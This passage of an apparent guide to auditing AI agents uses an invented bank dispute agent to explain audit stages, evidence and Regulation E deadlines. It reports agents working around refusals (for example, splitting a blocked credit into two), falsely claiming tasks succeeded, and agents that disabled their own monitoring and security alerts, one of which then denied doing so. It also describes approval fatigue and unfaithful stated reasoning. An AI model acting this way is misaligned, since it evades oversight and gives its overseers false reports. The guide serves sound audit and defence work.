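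ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation and sets requirements for its AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which it develops, provides or uses AI. The bank must decide which activities the system covers, assess their risks and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, have senior management review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the bank can leave some out if it documents why.

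An auditor can test much of this. If the bank's procedure requires an impact assessment before an agent gets a new tool, the auditor can ask for the assessments and compare their dates with the release log. Under a control in the annex, an organisation decides at which stages to keep event logs, and must at least keep them while the system is in use. The auditor can check that the transfer-dispute agent has these logs. But the standard sets no limit on how many valid claims an agent may reject. A bank could set a target of 95% correct decisions, reach only 88%, record the shortfall, and start work on a correction. It might well still conform, because it found the problem through its management system and responded.

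An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of a particular agent. A bank can also limit the certificate's scope to the unit that builds its internal chatbots and leave out the dispute department. Even when the department is in scope, auditors visit about once a year in a three-year cycle and look at samples, while the bank may change its agent's instructions weekly.

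Product certification is a separate activity with its own standard, ISO/IEC 17065. According to ISO/IEC, a product certification scheme can draw on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests. Such a scheme could set requirements for an agent's actions, but someone would first have to write them.

### What auditors can check against the NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST offers no certificate for it. It groups desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

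Many of the outcomes in the NIST framework are too general to serve as audit criteria. One is that an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI. As with the federal guidance on models, the auditor needs a commitment in the bank's own policy, for instance that its lawyers will review the agent's instructions within ten working days of any change in Regulation E. The auditor could then conclude that the bank kept its commitment, but not that the agent "complies with NIST". The framework is still useful for spotting gaps, for example if a bank has assigned nobody to decide when to switch an agent off.

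### New guidance on agents

Much of the recent guidance from auditing bodies concerns agents that auditors use rather than agents they audit. One example is *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published on 30 March by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom. The FRC describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The guidance is for the technical teams that build AI tools inside audit firms.

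The FRC assumes that a firm will certify each tool for a particular use. A tool certified to summarise board minutes would need another check before the firm used it to review contracts for leases. The firm may recertify the tool if an update materially changes its performance, if problems appear, if auditing standards change, or after some time has passed. Since audit firms usually can't inspect a language model's training data or internal logic, the FRC gives more weight to tests of the model's output. These tests can include ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of other cases, and cases chosen to expose known weaknesses. The firm may test a component in its own setting even if the supplier provides outside assurance about it.

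The FRC also describes how components that work individually can fail together. It distinguishes three risks, which could take the following forms in the transfer-dispute agent:

- **Amplification.** The model misreads one date by a day, and later steps use it to reject a whole series of transfers.
- **Information distortion.** One component summarises the customer's report and another summarises the summary, until a crucial detail has disappeared.
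- **Interface failure.** A fraud tool returns "high" to mean high confidence that the customer made the transfer, and the agent reads it as a high risk of fraud.

During a long task, an agent may also compress its original instructions to save space and gradually drift from its goal. The FRC suggests keeping a record of the goal, the system's current state and key intermediate results. The guidance would give a bank's auditor good questions to ask about any agent, although it isn't addressed to banks.

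In one of the FRC's examples, an AI tool compares each control with its criteria and adds up the results. The overall result may be too favourable because nobody has asked the tool to look for weaknesses that several controls share. A human auditor with a checklist can make the same mistake.

The IIA has general material on AI. Its *Artificial intelligence in internal auditing* page offers an auditing framework covering an organisation's AI strategy and governance, with supporting questionnaires for boards, audit committees and risk managers. Its June 2026 webinar, *Agentic AI*, encouraged auditors to start thinking about agents even if their plans for the year didn't include any. A practice guide from IIA Netherlands and ISACA sets out five stages for internal auditors' own use of generative AI, from basic prompting to autonomous audit agents.

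An article ISACA published in 2025 gives more specific advice on agents under audit. It recommends that firms register each agent's account as they would an employee's, keep the agent's logic under version control, and log who or what started each action, the reason for it, and the options the agent rejected. It also recommends that attempts to cross a set boundary trigger an alert or a review. The article is one practitioner's advice and does not carry ITAF's authority.

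NIST has concentrated on security. In August 2025 it proposed versions of its catalogue of security controls for single agents and for teams of agents, and in February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. ISAE 3000 and the AICPA's attestation standards contain no requirements specific to agents. Their general wording doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, but it leaves the hardest choices to the auditor. Two accountants auditing the same agent could both believe they had sufficient evidence, one after reading 25 traces and the other after reading 2,500.

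### Illustration: three engagements, three conclusions

The bank in the running example is a service organisation because it also uses its transfer-dispute agent to handle disputes for two smaller banks. Regulation E gives a bank ten business days from the customer's report to finish its investigation or, in most cases, post a provisional credit. A customer can report by phone, and the bank may ask for written confirmation. The agent's instructions wrongly start the ten days when the written confirmation arrives. The agent follows them exactly, so customers who phone first and write later may get their money too late.

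| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Internal audit | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August, covering January to June | September | November |
| Criteria | Trust Services Criteria for security and availability | Regulation E and the bank's policy | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Work | Tests of access rights, change approvals and backups | Comparison of 60 phoned-in disputes with the regulation | Review of risk assessments, monitoring, internal audits and corrections |
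| Conclusion | The controls met the criteria throughout the period | The bank posted 14 of the 60 credits too late | The management system conforms to the standard |
| Main readers | The two smaller banks | The bank's managers and board | Anyone to whom the bank shows the certificate |

The SOC 2 auditor checked that a manager had approved every change to the agent's instructions. A manager had approved the faulty text, so the control worked as described. If the bank had included processing integrity in the audit, the auditor would have compared the agent's work with the bank's commitments to its clients. The auditor might then have found the late credits, if those commitments mentioned the legal deadline.

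In September, internal audit reports a breach because of 14 late credits. By November the bank has corrected the instructions, paid what it owed and recorded the cause. The certification auditor treats the September finding as evidence that the bank's internal audits work and that it corrects its mistakes, which helps the bank obtain its certificate.

The smaller banks are in the worst position. Their customers also received late credits, and each bank remains responsible for its own compliance with Regulation E. The banks received a clean report on security and availability in August, but they won't see the internal audit report unless the larger bank shares it or their contract entitles them to it.

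## What are the stages of an audit, from mandate to follow-up?

An internal auditor found the bank's late credits by comparing the dates in 60 cases with the time limits in Regulation E. The auditor first had to get access to the records, find out what the agent consisted of and establish when those limits start to run. A mistake in any of these steps could have led to a clean report.

Epsom and Ewell Borough Council, an English local authority, lists the steps in the IIA's standards. Planning comes first and covers communication about the engagement, a risk assessment, objectives and scope, criteria, and resources. The auditors then do the work, report the results and monitor the action plans. Agents add work at the start, because a bank may not know how many agents it has or what they can access. The invented September audit of the transfer-dispute agent illustrates each stage. It covers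 about 5,000 disputes that customers reported between 1 January and 30 June 2026.

### Mandate and acceptance

An auditor first establishes who wants the conclusion, what question it should answer and whether the evidence exists. An outside accountant records this in an engagement letter, while an internal auditor uses an agreed memo. In the illustration, the board's audit committee asks whether the bank met Regulation E's requirements in the disputes its agent handled. "Is the agent safe?" would have been a poor mandate because no rule defines what counts as safe.

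Access is often harder to arrange for agents than for ordinary software because vendors hold part of the evidence. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a prototype tool for auditing agents that employees build themselves. The researchers tried it on six scenarios, including a custom chatbot whose private configuration the tool couldn't inspect. The tool marked the configuration as "not externally verifiable" and listed the evidence needed to verify it. Six scenarios with known answers can't show how often the tool would miss a real fault, but human auditors could usefully follow the same practice of reporting what they can't verify and what evidence they would need. If an auditor learns in September that the vendor has deleted all traces from before June, the audit committee needs to be told then that the audit can't reach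 a conclusion about January.

### Inventory

The auditor next lists every agent within the mandate, with its model, instructions, tools, credentials and memory, and names an owner for each. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a signed inventory the first step of their audit protocol. Their inventory also records the chain of delegation, which shows who gave the agent its authority and where it can pass that authority on. An auditor who uses an AI agent for the audit has to list that agent's parts too.

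A product team's list tends to describe the system the team meant to build. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest checking the inventory against the identity provider, which issues accounts; the secret store, which holds passwords and keys; and the settings of the gateway that tool calls pass through. In the illustration, the product team lists one account for the agent, but the identity provider shows a second, left over from a pilot project, that can still make payments to other banks.

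The auditor should also ask for every account that existed at any time in the audit period, not just those that exist on the day of the audit, because an agent may create short-lived accounts, as in ISACA's container example. The inventory should show what the agent may store in memory, how long it keeps it and who can edit it, because anyone who can change a note about a customer may be able to change the agent's next decision.

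### The system boundary

The auditor then decides which of these parts the conclusion will cover, diagrams them, and lists the exclusions. Since the criterion is Regulation E, the boundary in the illustration has to start where the bank receives a customer's report and end where the customer receives the money and the letter.

Much of the dispute-handling process lies outside the software. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* (Sonbuchner, 2025) reviews violations that Federal Reserve examiners have seen and suggests that compliance officers check how disputes reach the right desk from tellers, receptionists and email inboxes. If the auditor counts time from when the agent opens a case, a dispute that sat in an inbox for four days will appear four days newer than it is.

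The auditor also needs to know whether the records are complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every record that supports a conclusion to state which population it came from, what was left out and why, and whether the observation finished. Their rule is that "unknown scope is not coverage". In the illustration, the call-centre and inbox logs show 5,030 disputes, but the agent has traces for only 5,000. Staff had handled the other 30 by hand during an outage. The auditor excludes them and will say so in the report.

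### Risk rating

The auditor uses a risk rating to decide where to spend time. The OCC's risk tiers rank whole uses of AI, but an auditor also has to rank the possible failures within one agent. For the transfer-dispute agent, the auditor puts late credits and wrongful rejections first because they hurt customers and break the law. Payments through an unexpected account come next, and clumsy wording in the agent's internal notes comes last.

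The $1,000 limit does not by itself make the agent low-risk, because a fault in its instructions affects every similar case until someone corrects it, whereas a clerk's mistake usually affects one. A fault can also spread between agents. If the bank's card-claims agent copied its deadline text from the transfer-dispute agent, an error in that text would make both wrong. The Federal Reserve's guidance on models excludes agents, but it advises banks to consider aggregate risk where several models rely on the same data or assumptions.

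A year without incidents is weak evidence of low risk. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more work than people can properly review. Reviewers begin to approve work by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a failure exposes it.

### Criteria: what Regulation E requires

The auditor now turns the law into statements precise enough to test. The relevant text is *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It gives the bank ten business days after receiving a customer's oral or written notice of an error to determine whether an error occurred. The bank must correct any error within one business day of that determination and report the result within three business days of finishing the investigation.

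A bank that can't finish its investigation in ten business days may take up to 45 days from the notice if it provisionally credits the account within those ten days. The credit must cover the full amount of the alleged error, with interest where applicable. The bank must tell the customer the amount and date within two business days of crediting, and let them use the money during the investigation. It may hold back up to $50 if it has a reasonable basis for believing the transfer was unauthorised and has met the regulation's conditions for making the customer bear part of the loss. It doesn't have to give the credit if it required written confirmation and received none within ten business days of the oral notice, or if the account falls under separate rules on securities credit.

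Some transfers allow more time. The last column applies the limits to a notice that the bank received on Monday 2 March 2026.

| Disputed transfer | Decide or credit within | Finish, after crediting, within | Deadlines for a notice on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most transfers | 10 business days | 45 days | 16 March and 16 April |
| Point-of-sale debit card transaction, or a transfer not initiated within a state | 10 business days | 90 days | 16 March and 31 May |
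| Transfer within 30 days after the account's first deposit | 20 business days | 90 days | 30 March and 31 May |

Under the official commentary, *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, the 90-day exception for point-of-sale transactions also covers mail and telephone orders, but not cash machine withdrawals, even those made inside a shop. An agent that sees a supermarket's name beside a withdrawal could easily apply the wrong limit.

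If the bank rejects a claim, it must explain its findings in writing and mention the customer's right to request the documents it relied on. If it takes back a provisional credit, it must tell the customer the date and amount, and honour cheques and preauthorised payments for five business days without charging the customer. Sonbuchner notes that the burden of proof lies with the bank, which must credit the account unless it can establish that the customer authorised the transfer. A language model could wrongly place that burden on the customer by rejecting claims that lack proof of fraud.

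An auditor who lists only the deadlines will miss breaches of other rules. According to Sonbuchner, banks may not require customers to visit a branch, contact the merchant, swear an affidavit or file a police report before an investigation starts. An agent that asked for a police report and waited for it would break this rule even if its own timer showed no delay. The auditor in the illustration adds the rule to the list, along with the bank's policy that a staff member must read the case file before approving any credit above $1,000.

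### Matching criteria to controls

For each criterion, the auditor identifies the control that should ensure the agent meets it. A criterion without a control is a finding, even if no customer has been harmed. The table shows part of the result for the transfer-dispute agent.

| Requirement (illustration) | What the agent could do wrong | Control | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide or credit within 10 business days of the notice | Start the count when written confirmation arrives | Deadline in the agent's instructions, which a manager approves | Recalculate the deadline for disputes that customers phoned in | Call records, instructions, account postings |
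| Credit the full alleged amount | Credit $1,000 on a $1,400 claim and treat the duty as met | Block on credits above $1,000, with transfer of the case to staff | Compare claims with credits, and check when staff received the larger cases | Customers' reports, case queue, account postings |
| Reject a claim only after a reasonable investigation | Rely on a correct password and ignore the account's history | Program that prevents a rejection until the agent has retrieved the required records | Investigate a sample of rejected claims again | Traces, account history, decision letters |
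| Follow the correct procedure when taking back a credit | Debit the account at once, but send the letter for a delayed debit | Letter template tied to the debit method | Compare letters with the dates of debits | Letters, account postings |
| Read the file before approving a credit above $1,000 (bank policy) | Summarise a doubtful claim so confidently that staff approve it | Approval by trained dispute staff | Check review times and refusals, and plant errors | Approval log, results of planted cases |

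Sonbuchner recommends the test in the third row for claims that people have denied, and it works equally well for claims an agent has denied. But the auditor must look beyond the agent's search results. If the bank has no agreement with the third party that received the money, the CFPB requires it to look beyond the payment instructions when its other records could help. Those records might include recent account activity or the distance between the payee and the customer's usual area. If the agent's transaction query never returns locations, the agent can't consider them, and neither can an auditor who reads only its traces.

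### Testing design effectiveness

The auditor reads the instructions and settings, follows a case from start to finish, and runs test cases in a copy of the system. In the illustration, a customer phones on 2 March and the bank receives the written confirmation on 9 March. The law requires a decision or a credit by 16 March, but the agent's instructions allow until 23 March, so the first control fails on design. Testing whether the agent followed those instructions would only measure how many customers the error affected.

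The $1,000 block protects the bank's money, but it can delay credits on larger claims. A $1,400 claim still needs a $1,400 credit within ten business days. If the agent spends nine of those days on the case before passing it on, staff have one day left. The auditor therefore recommends that the agent hand over large claims by the second day.

The auditor also needs to test what an agent does after a guardrail blocks it. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, one person described refusing several requests and then seeing the agent continue by another approach. The auditor can block a $1,400 credit in the test system and see whether the agent posts two credits of $700. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) offers a useful set-up for such tests. It puts agents in simulated services, hides the rules that decide whether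 they pass, and compares the state of the system before and after each run. Here, the auditor would compare account balances and so would not need to trust the agent's report of what it did.

The design of the approval step passes. Dispute staff have the training and authority to refuse, and they can see the full file on screen. They don't earn a bonus for closing cases quickly, which satisfies the advice in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) to keep oversight away from people who benefit from an approval.

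### Testing operating effectiveness

At this stage, the auditor takes records from the whole period and notes every exception. The number of records needed is a separate statistical question. In the illustration's approval log, staff approved 412 of 415 requests for large credits, and half of the approvals took less than nine seconds, which is too short to read a dispute file.

An approval rate of 99% is good reason to suspect carelessness, though the agent may have been right almost every time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after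 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than a bank's staff, because they weren't working on their own projects. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants did better but still approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions shown in prompts, depending on how the researchers had set up the permissions.

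*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests a more direct test, in which the auditor plants known errors in an agent's output and sees whether reviewers catch them. The auditor in the illustration gets permission from the head of the dispute department to add 20 requests to the queue, each for a test account whose history plainly contradicts the claim. Staff approve 17 of them. The planted cases show how staff behaved in September, and the review times show that the problem already existed between January and June. The auditor concludes that the control is well designed but ineffective in operation.

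The planted cases should resemble real mistakes, since an absurd claim tests only whether staff are paying any attention. The bank must also make sure that these cases don't trigger real payments or end up in its complaint statistics. Once staff know about the exercise, they may pay closer attention only for a while.

### Weighing findings

An auditor weighs a finding by its consequence, its frequency and whether the harm can be reversed. Anthropic combined consequence and reversibility in one scale when it graded sessions in its coding agent from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace scored 0, damage such as deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This second scale is worth using in audits because a harmful payment that a manager ordered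 points to a different control than a payment the agent chose to make.

| Finding (illustration) | Consequence | Frequency | Reversibility | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent counts from the written confirmation | Customers go without money the law entitles them to | 14 of 60 phoned-in disputes | Bank can pay what it owes, but can't undo a customer's missed rent | High |
| Old pilot account can make payments | Money could leave the bank without approval | No payments in the period | Bank may not recover the money | High |
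| Staff approve large credits unread | Bank pays invalid claims | 17 of 20 planted errors | Bank can reverse most credits until it makes them final | Medium |
| Some rejection letters omit the right to documents | Customers may not challenge a decision | 2 of 40 letters | Bank can send new letters and reopen cases | Low |

Multiplying three scores would give the pilot account a rating of zero, since nobody has used it. But even a rare failure needs a high rating if its consequences are severe and permanent. The letters belong in the report despite their low rating because they broke the law.

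The 14 late credits are one finding because they have one cause. Listing them separately would make the report longer and obscure that one correction can prevent them all. The bank can also learn more from the cause than from the count, because any customer who phoned first and wrote later could have received the money late, including many outside the sample.

A mistake that can be corrected early in a case may become permanent later. Sonbuchner explains that once a bank has told a customer that a provisional credit is final, it generally can't take the money back, even if it later learns that the customer authorised the transfer. An agent that sends this notice without a check can therefore make a correctable mistake permanent. The auditor should rate an unchecked "final" notice more severely than an unchecked provisional credit of the same size.

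### The report

The IIA wants an audit report to be complete enough for a reader to reach the same conclusions as the auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must sign it, even if AI systems gathered the evidence.

A conclusion can apply to a date or a period, and the difference matters a great deal for a system that changes often. For a conclusion as of 30 June, the auditor examines the agent's configuration on that day, but for one covering January to June, the auditor needs evidence about every version that ran in those months. If the bank had corrected the deadline on 29 June, that control's design could have passed on 30 June, but the auditor would still have concluded that the bank broke the law during the period. A customer who complains about March needs a conclusion that covers the period, while a bank that wants to know whether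 it can safely expand the agent's work may care more about the agent's configuration on the later date.

In the illustration, the conclusion on deadlines could read:

> The bank did not comply with the time limits for provisional credit in 12 CFR 1005.11(c) for some disputes that customers reported by phone between 1 January and 30 June 2026. We consider the failure material. In 14 of 60 randomly selected disputes, the bank posted the credit late because the agent, following its instructions, counted the time limit from the customer's written confirmation. This conclusion covers versions 11 to 14 of the instructions. It does not cover later versions, 30 disputes that staff handled during an outage, or the vendor's development of the language model.

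"The agent is not compliant with Regulation E" would be shorter but harder to defend. The duties fall on the bank, the agent met many of the regulation's requirements, and the bank may have replaced the agent's instructions by the time anyone reads the report. The two smaller banks could also use the longer wording to work out which of their customers to look for, if they ever see it.

### Follow-up

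During follow-up, the auditor checks whether the bank's corrections repaired the harm and removed its cause. The auditor confirms that the bank looked for late credits among all the phoned-in disputes, not only the 14 in the sample. In February, the auditor recalculates the deadlines for disputes from December and January. A closed ticket or an email from the product team isn't enough to close the finding.

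Repairs differ from those in a department run by people. Sonbuchner often recommends retraining, but a course for dispute staff won't change the agent's instructions. An edit to those instructions affects every case at once, including cases it wasn't meant to change, so the bank should rerun all its test disputes afterward. Moving the deadline into a small program outside the model would be a more reliable repair, because the agent could no longer misread it.

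The approval step is harder to fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft argues that people should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Amazon's agent platform lets operators confirm an action or take over and change its details. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may find more to dislike in a plan, but the figures are also consistent with people reviewing more carefully when they have less to approve.

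The bank could also replace the staff with an automated check. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, far more than the testers did, though the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The study covered coding commands, so the bank would have to test its own check on disputed transfers. It would also have to change its policy. Whichever remedy the bank chooses, the auditor should plant errors again afterwards.

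### When to reopen an audit

The auditor should plan for change from the beginning. That means asking for the change log before choosing a sample, drawing cases from each important version, and agreeing with the bank on which later events will require new work. In the illustration, these events are:

- **A new model version.** The auditor reruns the whole set of test disputes.
- **New instructions.** The auditor compares the changed text with the law and retests the affected types of dispute.
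- **A new tool.** The inventory and boundary come first, since a tool that closes accounts would bring other laws into the audit.
- **A new permission.** The auditor looks for controls that relied on the agent not having it. For example, nobody needed to review outgoing payments while the agent couldn't make any.
- **A new memory policy.** If the bank extends the agent's notes from three months to two years, the auditor compares similar claims from customers with and without an earlier rejection.

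A change in the law, a serious incident or a new purpose should also reopen the audit. Most changes don't require repeating the whole audit. The table of controls shows which controls depend on the altered part, so only those need retesting. For example, correcting a spelling in a letter template doesn't require a new test of the payment limit.

Some changes won't appear in the bank's own log. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions of its coding agent on several plans would run in auto mode by default from 14 August. Administrators could lock a different setting for their organisation, and enterprise customers kept the old default for the time being. But a firm on an affected plan that hadn't locked the setting could lose a human approval step without changing anything itself. An auditor who relies on such a step should check whether the firm has locked the setting that requires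 it, and whether someone reads the vendor's notices.

### Continuous auditing and management's monitoring

If an agent changes every week, an annual audit leaves long gaps. Continuous auditing fills some of them by running the auditor's tests automatically as new records arrive. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) proposes a framework for this in which the audit layer uses evidence from daily operations to check claims about governance against policies and thresholds.

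Managers may watch the same records as auditors, but they do so to run the agent. They choose their own alerts and fix what they find. Auditors choose their tests from the audit criteria, get the data without going through the product team, and report to the board. They also test whether management's monitoring works.

In the illustration, the dispute department had a dashboard that was meant to turn red whenever the agent missed a deadline. It stayed green from January to June because it used the deadlines the agent supplied. A continuous audit test would have calculated the deadlines from the call-centre records instead, and could have flagged the first late credit in January. But such a test checks only what someone has programmed it to check, so it would still pass a credit that arrived on time for half the correct amount.

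The separation between the two can also gradually disappear. Suppose dispute staff find the auditor's alerts so useful that they start each morning with them and switch off their own dashboard. The alerts have then become one of the bank's controls, and the internal auditor who maintains them can't give an independent opinion on whether that control works. The dispute department should build and run its own version of the test, and the auditor should go back to checking the department's work.

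## What counts as evidence of what an agent did?

The dispute department's dashboard stayed green for six months because it took its deadlines from the agent it was supposed to monitor. An auditor can make the same mistake with any record that comes from the agent or the people who run it. Auditors therefore check that evidence is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it to support the conclusion, and appropriate, meaning it is reliable and relevant to the criterion.

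Collecting more evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. If the bank's traces all start on the day the written confirmation arrived, an auditor who reads 5,000 of them will learn no more about when customers first phoned than one who reads ten. A recording of one customer's call is relevant and reliable, but it can't support a conclusion about 5,000 disputes. Reliability depends largely on the source. Auditors put more trust in a record from outside the activity under audit, especially if they obtained it themselves rather than getting a copy from the department.

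### The records an agent leaves

Which records are relevant depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a customer received a credit on time needs only the call-centre log and the account ledger, but finding out why it was late also requires the instructions the agent was following.

The trace is usually the only record that links all the agent's steps in a case. Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem* argues that such records are becoming the primary source of evidence for continuous assurance at many leading organisations, while interviews become much less important. Deloitte sells assurance and gives no figures, but the argument is plausible for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day, since no manager could remember them all. Deloitte also calls for independent confirmation that the records are complete and reliable. A trace contains only what its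 developers chose to log, and the team under audit often runs the logging software.

Access logs are a useful check on the trace because they are created by the system the agent accesses. If the trace shows that the agent opened one customer's history, but the customer database logged it opening three, the trace is incomplete and the auditor has two unexplained accesses to investigate. The access log doesn't show why the agent opened them, so the auditor needs both records.

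An approval record shows whose login approved a credit and how long the request was open, but not whether the person read the file.

Configuration history shows which model, instructions and permissions applied on a given day, but the version in the bank's files may differ from the one that ran. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning, and they want auditors to record the configuration in force at run time. For the transfer-dispute agent, that means having both the approved settings file and a log entry from the running system that lists the rules it loaded.

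An agent's memory is easy to lose because agents overwrite it. If the agent's notes in March described a customer as a frequent complainer and someone deleted the remark in May, an auditor reading the current notes couldn't tell that the remark might have influenced the March decision. The bank needs a snapshot of the notes the agent retrieved for each case.

Effects in other systems are often the strongest evidence of what an agent did. The ledger shows whether money moved, and the mailing system shows whether a letter went out, but neither shows why the agent acted.

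### One disputed transfer, field by field

In this invented case, a customer phones the bank on Monday 2 March 2026 to report an unauthorised transfer of $640. The written confirmation arrives on 9 March. The agent posts a provisional credit on 20 March and closes its work on the credit. The table shows the agent's trace.

| Field in the trace (illustration) | Value | What it proves | What it leaves open |
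|---|---|---|---|
| Start of case | Letter in the disputes inbox, 9 March | What triggered the agent | Whether the customer had contacted the bank earlier |
| Account | The agent's own account | Which credentials the agent used | Whether anyone else could use them |
| Versions | Instructions, version 12; vendor's model version | Which text and model the software called | Whether the instructions were lawful |
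| Input | Full text of the letter | What the agent received | Whether the letter is genuine |
| Model output | "Credit due by 23 March" | What the model returned | Whether the date is right, and what led to it |
| Transaction query | Request, and 38 transactions returned | What account data the agent had | Whether the query left any out |
| Limit check | Allowed: $640 is below $1,000 | That the guardrail ran | Whether it would have stopped a larger credit |
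| Credit function | $640 on 20 March, with a ledger reference | That the agent requested the credit and got a reply | Whether the money reached the right account |
| Final report | "Credit posted within the legal time limit" | What the agent reported | Whether the report is true |

Every field except the last two quotations is accurate, and an auditor who read only the trace would probably pass the case. The call-centre log shows that the ten business days ran from 2 March to 16 March, so the credit was four business days late. The auditor also needs to check the ledger to confirm that the reference belongs to a real posting in this customer's account.

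When an outside vendor supplies the model, the bank has to keep much of this evidence itself. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, advises them to preserve the request and response identifiers, the tool calls and their own application records when OpenAI's monitoring blocks an agent. The monitoring can lag behind the agent, so an action may be complete before OpenAI stops the work, and stopping the work doesn't undo the action. Only the bank's records would show whether a credit had already gone out. The identifiers let an auditor match the bank's trace to the vendor's.

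### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An auditor who doubts a decision might give the agent the same case again. The result may differ even if nobody has tampered with anything. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with this randomness turned off, rounding differences on the vendor's servers can occasionally change a word, and an early change can alter everything after it. The vendor may also have replaced the model, and the agent's memory will have changed.

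The outside world changes too. Suppose the agent rejects a claim in June, when the account shows no foreign transactions, and a delayed one posts in July. A rerun in September might grant the claim, but that wouldn't show the June decision was unreasonable, because the agent couldn't have seen the July entry. To judge the decision, the auditor needs the account data as it stood when the agent made it.

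Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, separate replay from reproduction. Replay runs the recorded steps again, but gives the software the stored responses instead of querying live systems. For the $640 case, the bank would have to store:

- the exact text it sent to the model, including the instructions, the customer's letter and any notes from memory;
- the model's reply, its version and its settings, including any random seed;
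- every tool request and the full response;
- the permissions and policies in force, and the versions of the surrounding software.

Since the vendor's model may not give the same reply twice, the bank would replay the stored reply instead of calling the model again. The auditor can then confirm that the reply "Credit due by 23 March" led to a posting on 20 March, and that the limit check ran in between. Replay can't show how likely the model was to choose 23 March. Estimating that takes many fresh runs, ideally starting from the same stored inputs.

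Replay also depends on developers declaring everything that affects a decision. If the agent checks a list of suspicious payees that developers left out of the configuration, the replay may end differently from the original run. Rhodes and Kang prove that their method works only if there are no hidden inputs, and acknowledge that checking the trace alone can't find them.

### The agent's report of its own work

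An agent's final report is convenient because it condenses dozens of steps into a sentence, but it is also the record that the agent controls most directly. *MCAIR* (2026) calls a completion report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent finished a task when the recorded steps don't support this. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. An auditor can take the same approach, since a false report is useless as evidence whatever caused it.

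Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where the database state shows whether the agent succeeded. Agents designed to give an explicit completion signal claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success because agents declared them finished after little exploration, so a bank can't assume that an agent's reports on routine disputes are safer to accept.

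The same paper found that AI judges, which read an agent's steps and decide whether it succeeded, were often wrong. In one set of tests they treated confident wording as a sign of completion, and in AppWorld they treated long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. Simple statistical classifiers that used the sequence of software calls did much better, scoring 0.95, where chance is 0.5. Where a ledger exists, it is better still because it shows the outcome directly.

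Evidence from real use is consistent with this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found (not of all sessions). It also notes that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. Several matching reports from a team of agents may therefore all come from one unchecked claim.

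*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On 6 October, the company discovered that an agent assigned to migrate a program had removed the program's monitoring integration to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it hadn't. In the other incident, on 3 October, an agent disabled automatic alerts to the security team. It had been told earlier not to send messages while searching Slack, the workplace chat service, and treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts.

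In both cases, the agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards and interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behaviour could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. An auditor could reject the denial without one by comparing the program's code before and after the migration, which would show that the monitor was gone. An agent that can remove a monitor can also end the trace of what it does next, so the permission to change monitoring should belong to a different account.

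### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trace may preserve it. This text is tempting evidence because it looks like a record of why the agent acted. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the argument holds together from the reasoning to the answer and the reasoning affects the answer. To test the effect, the researchers insert different reasoning and check whether the model's conclusion changes.

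A simpler experiment adds a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint was probably a cause, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this experiment on 12 openly available reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. A 2025 study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

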